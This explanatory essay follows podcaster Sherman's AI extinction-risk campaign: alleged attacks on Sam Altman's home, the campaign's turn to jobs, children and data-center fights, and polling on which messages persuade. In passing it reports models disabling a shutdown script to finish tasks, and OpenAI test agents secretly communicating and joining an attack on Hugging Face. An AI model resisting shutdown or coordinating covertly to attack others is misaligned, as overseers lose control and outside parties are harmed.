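In the second, more serious case, prosecutors say that on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported that the charges against him included attempted murder and arson. He was carrying a document about AI's supposed danger to humanity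 and "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint described in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was probably his motive. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reported that he had also published six long essays online since January, including "A Eulogy for Man".

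No source links Sherman to either man. Goldman's article mentions him only because Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both protest groups, brought up a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Sherman interviews Elmore. In December 2025, Moreno-Gama wrote on Pause AI's chat server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". The phrase is no evidence that he saw the film, since people have used a clock near midnight as an image of catastrophe since the 1940s.

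Pause AI said that none of the 34 messages Moreno-Gama posted on its forum over two years explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The answer was a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Both groups had a clear rule against violence, which kept calls for it off their forums but evidently did not change his mind. Pause AI argues that without peaceful outlets, more people would act alone. That may well be true, but Moreno-Gama had found two such outlets and, if prosecutors are right, still acted alone.

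### Who should speak differently

Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but thinks anxious young people looking for a purpose can become radicalized when prominent figures keep telling them that extinction is imminent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against grouping people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring their concerns feeds resentment, and said the original Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

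After the attack, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), while also expressing sympathy for people who distrust technology. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Gizmodo replied that the executives had started such rhetoric. In 2015 Altman had said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". A frightened reader could have picked up the idea from him as easily as from any podcast, which makes it very hard to assign responsibility to one speaker.

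In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argued for toning down such rhetoric, using as an example the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a film co-directed by Sherman's guest Daniel Roher. In the trailer, someone speaks of people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Staying silent would be a kind of dishonesty for someone who sincerely believes that. But Sherman could drop the two-year date that the lab leaders never gave, the word "slaughtered", and any talk of what crowds might do to the labs without giving up any of his six premises or weakening his argument.

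It is also unclear how much violence a change of tone would prevent. In April 2026 Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related attacks, and not every grievance is about extinction. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, discusses the attack on Altman's home alongside one in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had supported a local building project. A note under Gibson's doormat read "No Data Centers". No court had yet established the facts of either case.

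## From extinction alone to jobs, children and data centers, mid-2025 to 2026

Sherman had a new organization within weeks of leaving CAIS. On June 5, 2025 he told listeners that a newly funded nonprofit was being set up, and in July he gave them a first look at The AI Risk Network, which publishes *For Humanity* and planned to run five shows. The nonprofit behind it is GuardRailNow. On the jobs site Idealist, the network called itself YouTube's first "AI-Extinction-Risk-Only Network" for the general public.

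The show soon covered more than extinction. By September 2026 its guests had included a mother of five who calls ChatGPT her "AI husband", a Texas farmer worried about dry wells and a former emergency manager who investigates battery fires. The AI Risk Network still described the show that autumn as "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can).

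Sherman had covered present-day harms before. In August 2024 he talked to the actor Erik Passoja about protecting performers' digital identities, and in January 2025 to Tara Steele, who runs the Safe AI for Children Alliance, about deepfakes. Both conversations also covered extinction. The 2023 episode with mothers appealed to them as parents, but it was about the end of the world rather than present-day harms. In late 2025, guests began arguing against leading with extinction at all.

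Sherman also removed some older material. In October 2024 he had interviewed Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI cofounder whose alleged threats sent OpenAI's offices into lockdown thirteen months later. Kirchner said in the interview that he was willing to die for the cause and wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. Weiss-Blatt (2025), in *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, reported that Sherman deleted the interview after Kirchner disappeared and publicly begged Kirchner not to do anything violent. *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, which had about 60,000 views, is also gone. Removing this material may keep it from another unstable listener, but it also makes it harder to check what Sherman broadcast.

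### The case for changing the message

The journalist Jacob Ward made the first direct challenge to Sherman's focus on extinction alone in December 2025. He argued that the nearer danger is people losing the habit of deciding things for themselves, much as drivers who rely on Google Maps stop learning the way. According to The AI Risk Network, he also said that talking only about extinction alienates the public and weakens AI safety work. In January 2026 Maxime Fournes, the new head of PauseAI Global, suggested to Sherman that lost jobs, harm to young people and disrupted towns could be the best "on-ramps" to concern about extinction.

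Peter Sparber, who had helped design the tobacco industry's successful fight against regulation, told Sherman in January 2026 that AI companies were copying it. He said an industry doesn't have to defeat a law, because it can delay enforcement and win over the regulators. He wanted a different target as well as a different message, and preferred to make unsafe AI bad for business through liability, investor pressure, outside standards and local resistance.

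Sherman seems to have accepted this. In December 2024 he had gone to Washington with Pause AI to lobby congressional staff for regulation. By March 2026, when he spoke at a Pause AI gathering in Brussels, he believed laws and treaties alone would not be enough, and the episode notes describe the "winning state" in Sparber's terms.

Liability is itself a kind of law, though, and it works only if someone can sue. Nobody would be left to sue over extinction. A company could settle with parents who sued over harm to their children, make its chatbot safe for teenagers, and carry on building superintelligence. Sparber's approach helps with Sherman's main worry only if the costs grow large enough to slow the whole business, or if investors start to demand protection against future disasters.

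In Brussels, Sherman debated Max Winga of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, on whether campaigners should talk about extinction directly or start with the harms people already see. The AI Risk Network's notes do not record who took which side. Sherman probably argued for starting with present-day harms, since the notes link him to Sparber's strategy and list community opposition to data centers among the topics. Winga is known for a speech called "A Stark Warning About AI Extinction", and ControlAI has paid for videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

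### The curiosity argument

Sherman still argues that AI threatens human extinction to people who have never heard the argument, and he now uses the curiosity argument that he put to Roher. A system built to explore has a reason to get past any limits that keep it from something new, and its superior intelligence gives it the means. Roher replied that the system might equally turn out benevolent, but he gave no reason to think the good outcome is as likely as the bad one.

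Curiosity is easier to picture than Bengio's unfinished tasks, but a company could answer that its product is not built to be curious. The experiments Ladish described to Sherman fit Bengio's version better, because models disabled a shutdown script to finish some math problems, which did not require curiosity.

Elena Schlossberg first heard the argument in the episode of May 2, 2026. She has fought data centers in Northern Virginia for twelve years and used to be a school counselor. She considers self-awareness part of intelligence and does not think current models have it. But she thought reliance on AI could end humanity through a mistake made too fast and on too large a scale to reverse. She compared this to *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than to *Terminator*.

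A listener has to believe much less to accept Schlossberg's version than Sherman's, since hers requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with aims of its own. If the danger is an error in a system that controls weapons or power grids, governments could respond by only keeping AI out of those systems and let the labs continue. Schlossberg, however, concluded that everyone should slow down.

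### The claim of 80 percent support

Sherman thinks the public already agrees with him and feels powerless. The Brussels notes mention "80% public support", and the notes to the Roher episode say polls show roughly 80 percent agreement about the risk, but neither names a poll. A 2024 episode put opposition to building superintelligence at 60 to 80 percent, so the later figure may be the top of that range.

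Named polls have found figures that high, but on other questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites all the results below except the last, which comes from the notes to Sherman's episode of September 3, 2026.

| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation, June 2025 | About 2,000 in each of five countries | AI's effect on jobs | 57% concerned |
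| Seismic Foundation, June 2025 | The same | AI's effect on relationships | 60% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 | Americans | AI permanently putting too many people out of work | 71% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 | Americans | AI used to cause political chaos | 77% worried |
| Eurobarometer, 2025 | Europeans | Careful management of AI at work | 84% in favor |
| Heatmap News and Embold Research, August 2026 | Over 2,000 registered US voters | A data center near their home | 75% opposed |

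Losing control of AI is the concern closest to Sherman's subject, and Trippenbach and colleagues found it steady at around 60 percent in various polls. Some other poll may justify his figure of 80 percent, but a person can favor rules for AI at work, or object to a nearby data center, without thinking that AI might kill everyone. The British survey *UK Compass* shows how broadly the word "safety" can be used. Its 2,774 respondents preferred safety to economic opportunity in all six choices they were given, on matters such as copyright, digital ID and health service data.

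Even if the 80 percent figure is right, people may not care enough to act. In the five-country survey, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. This ranking may explain the poor turnout at protests better than powerlessness does, although both explanations could be true.

### Which messages work

Philip Trippenbach is the strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing and communications professionals working on AI risk. When he came on the show in March 2026, he had already tested the question Sherman and Winga were debating. In October 2025 his team surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, or about 3,500 times in total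 across the sample.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and extinction made up the bottom half, with extinction last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can easily imagine losing a child. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025.

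The test is decent evidence that extinction is a weak opening line, but it does not support Ward's claim that talking about extinction alienates people. Forced choices only rank messages against one another. They don't show whether the last-place message would persuade someone who heard it alone, or whether the first-place one would get anybody to sign a petition. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, which is a poor basis for a political movement. Wording also matters, since a single unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

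On the show, Trippenbach suggested that "this isn't fair" may be a stronger message than "we're all going to die". His results only partly support this, because inequality also did badly. He may have meant unfairness in a broader sense, since a person can resent losing a job to a machine without thinking about inequality in general.

*Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026), a report for the consultancy Teneo, surveyed 2,004 UK adults and 102 members of Parliament, and used a randomized trial to test which arguments changed people's attitudes. It concludes that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control now worry the public more than jobs do. This counts against treating jobs as the obvious way to interest people in AI risk, but it doesn't support extinction as a theme, because the list combines fraud with loss of control. Researchers at King's College London found widespread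 fear about AI's impact on jobs and society, but somewhat less concern among people about their own jobs.

The most useful test for Sherman came in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women responded to scripts, registering their reactions as they listened. The first script began with present-day harms, then argued that catastrophe was plausible because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

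Before the second round, in August, details emerged of an incident at OpenAI. AI agents in a test environment had found an unauthorized way to communicate, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

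This is awkward for Sherman's original case, which relied heavily on the labs' leaders admitting the danger, but it supports the order he has moved towards, with visible harms first and the larger danger afterwards. Engagious gave no sample size, and the second script differed from the first in other ways, so the story may not be the only reason the second one did better. Participants also supported the six proposed policies, including incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people about extinction to win such measures.

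An extinction warning can still spread widely when it comes from the right person. Jacob Coxon's warning went viral after he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) noted that Hubinger publicly backed it. Axios cofounder Jim VandeHei told Sherman that he saw more activity from lawmakers in the next 24 hours than at any time since AI arrived.

### Ng's objection

Andrew Ng criticizes this kind of research in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. His example is a large study by an unnamed UK group, in which messages about extinction largely failed, while those about warfare and the environment did better. That study is probably not Trippenbach's, which tested no environmental messages.

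Ng's criticism applies to some of what Sherman has broadcast. In August 2026 a former emergency manager named Gary came on Sherman's show to talk about battery fires. He had helped found a group opposing data centers in Round Rock, Texas, and had obtained the report on a local fire that took 44 firefighters nearly five hours to control. That fire was real, but Gary also chose the argument for its effect, recommending it because developers have answers ready for complaints about noise and water and none yet for fire.

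It is better to judge campaigners by whether they check that their claims are true and are open about what worries them most. Sherman was open with Schlossberg, at least, and explained the risk of extinction to him directly. The notes have also become more careful about facts. The episode with David Senter, the Texas farmer, cites a University of Texas estimate that data centers could use 3 to 9 percent of the state's water by 2040, but also says that no study has established that they harm livestock.

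Opponents can also be selective with figures. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, an April 2026 review of Roher's film, Weiss-Blatt notes that data centers in Maricopa County, Arizona, used 905 million gallons of water in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. Her figure and Senter's could both be right, since hers covers past use in one county and Senter's is a forecast for another state.

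### Data centers as a brake

Schlossberg sees fighting data centers as a way to slow AI down as well as to stop a local nuisance. She founded her coalition after Amazon proposed a campus in Prince William County in 2014. The coalition showed that Amazon would use 97 percent of the power from a planned transmission line that the public would pay for. It lost the first round but eventually won. She argues that companies would build less if they had to cover such costs themselves.

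It is less clear that this would make extinction less likely. A company refused in one county can apply in the next, and zoning boards have little say over what runs inside the buildings they approve. Yampolskiy told Sherman in September 2026 that he does not oppose computing power as such, only its use to build a "replacement for humanity". Local campaigns, however, would block a data center used to design medicines as well as one used to train a superintelligence.

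Timing is another difficulty. Jon Billow, whose firm makes and installs electrical equipment for data centers, told Sherman that a project promised in one year is more likely to take five to seven. If so, many of the data centers people are opposing would open after Sherman's own deadline for catastrophe. The labs might also reach dangerous systems with the computers they already have.

Sherman's best argument for the campaigns is that they raise morale. He said in June that when a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops one of the largest companies on earth, it becomes harder to believe the public is powerless. Opposition to local data centers rose from about 43 percent in August 2025 to 75 percent a year later, according to the poll his show cites, so he has joined a movement that is growing quickly. Whether its members will take up his larger cause is unknown. He asked Schlossberg how people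 at one of her meetings would respond to ten minutes on extinction. She was encouraging, but she is only one organizer, and a sympathetic one, so her answer doesn't show how others in the movement would respond.

### How many people hear it

GuardRailNow says its podcasts and videos "reach millions", without giving a count. The CAIS figure of more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers is more specific but dates from May 2025. The show had nine ratings on Apple Podcasts in June 2026, although listeners rarely leave ratings and its main platform is YouTube.

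Other groups have bought larger audiences. In April 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, which Sherman had asked for $10 million, has funded 30 projects through a digital media program and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

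These numbers measure attention, and exaggerated claims get more of it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said a video flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. People can also watch without being convinced. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show that 1.8 million people watched, and Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he himself leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".
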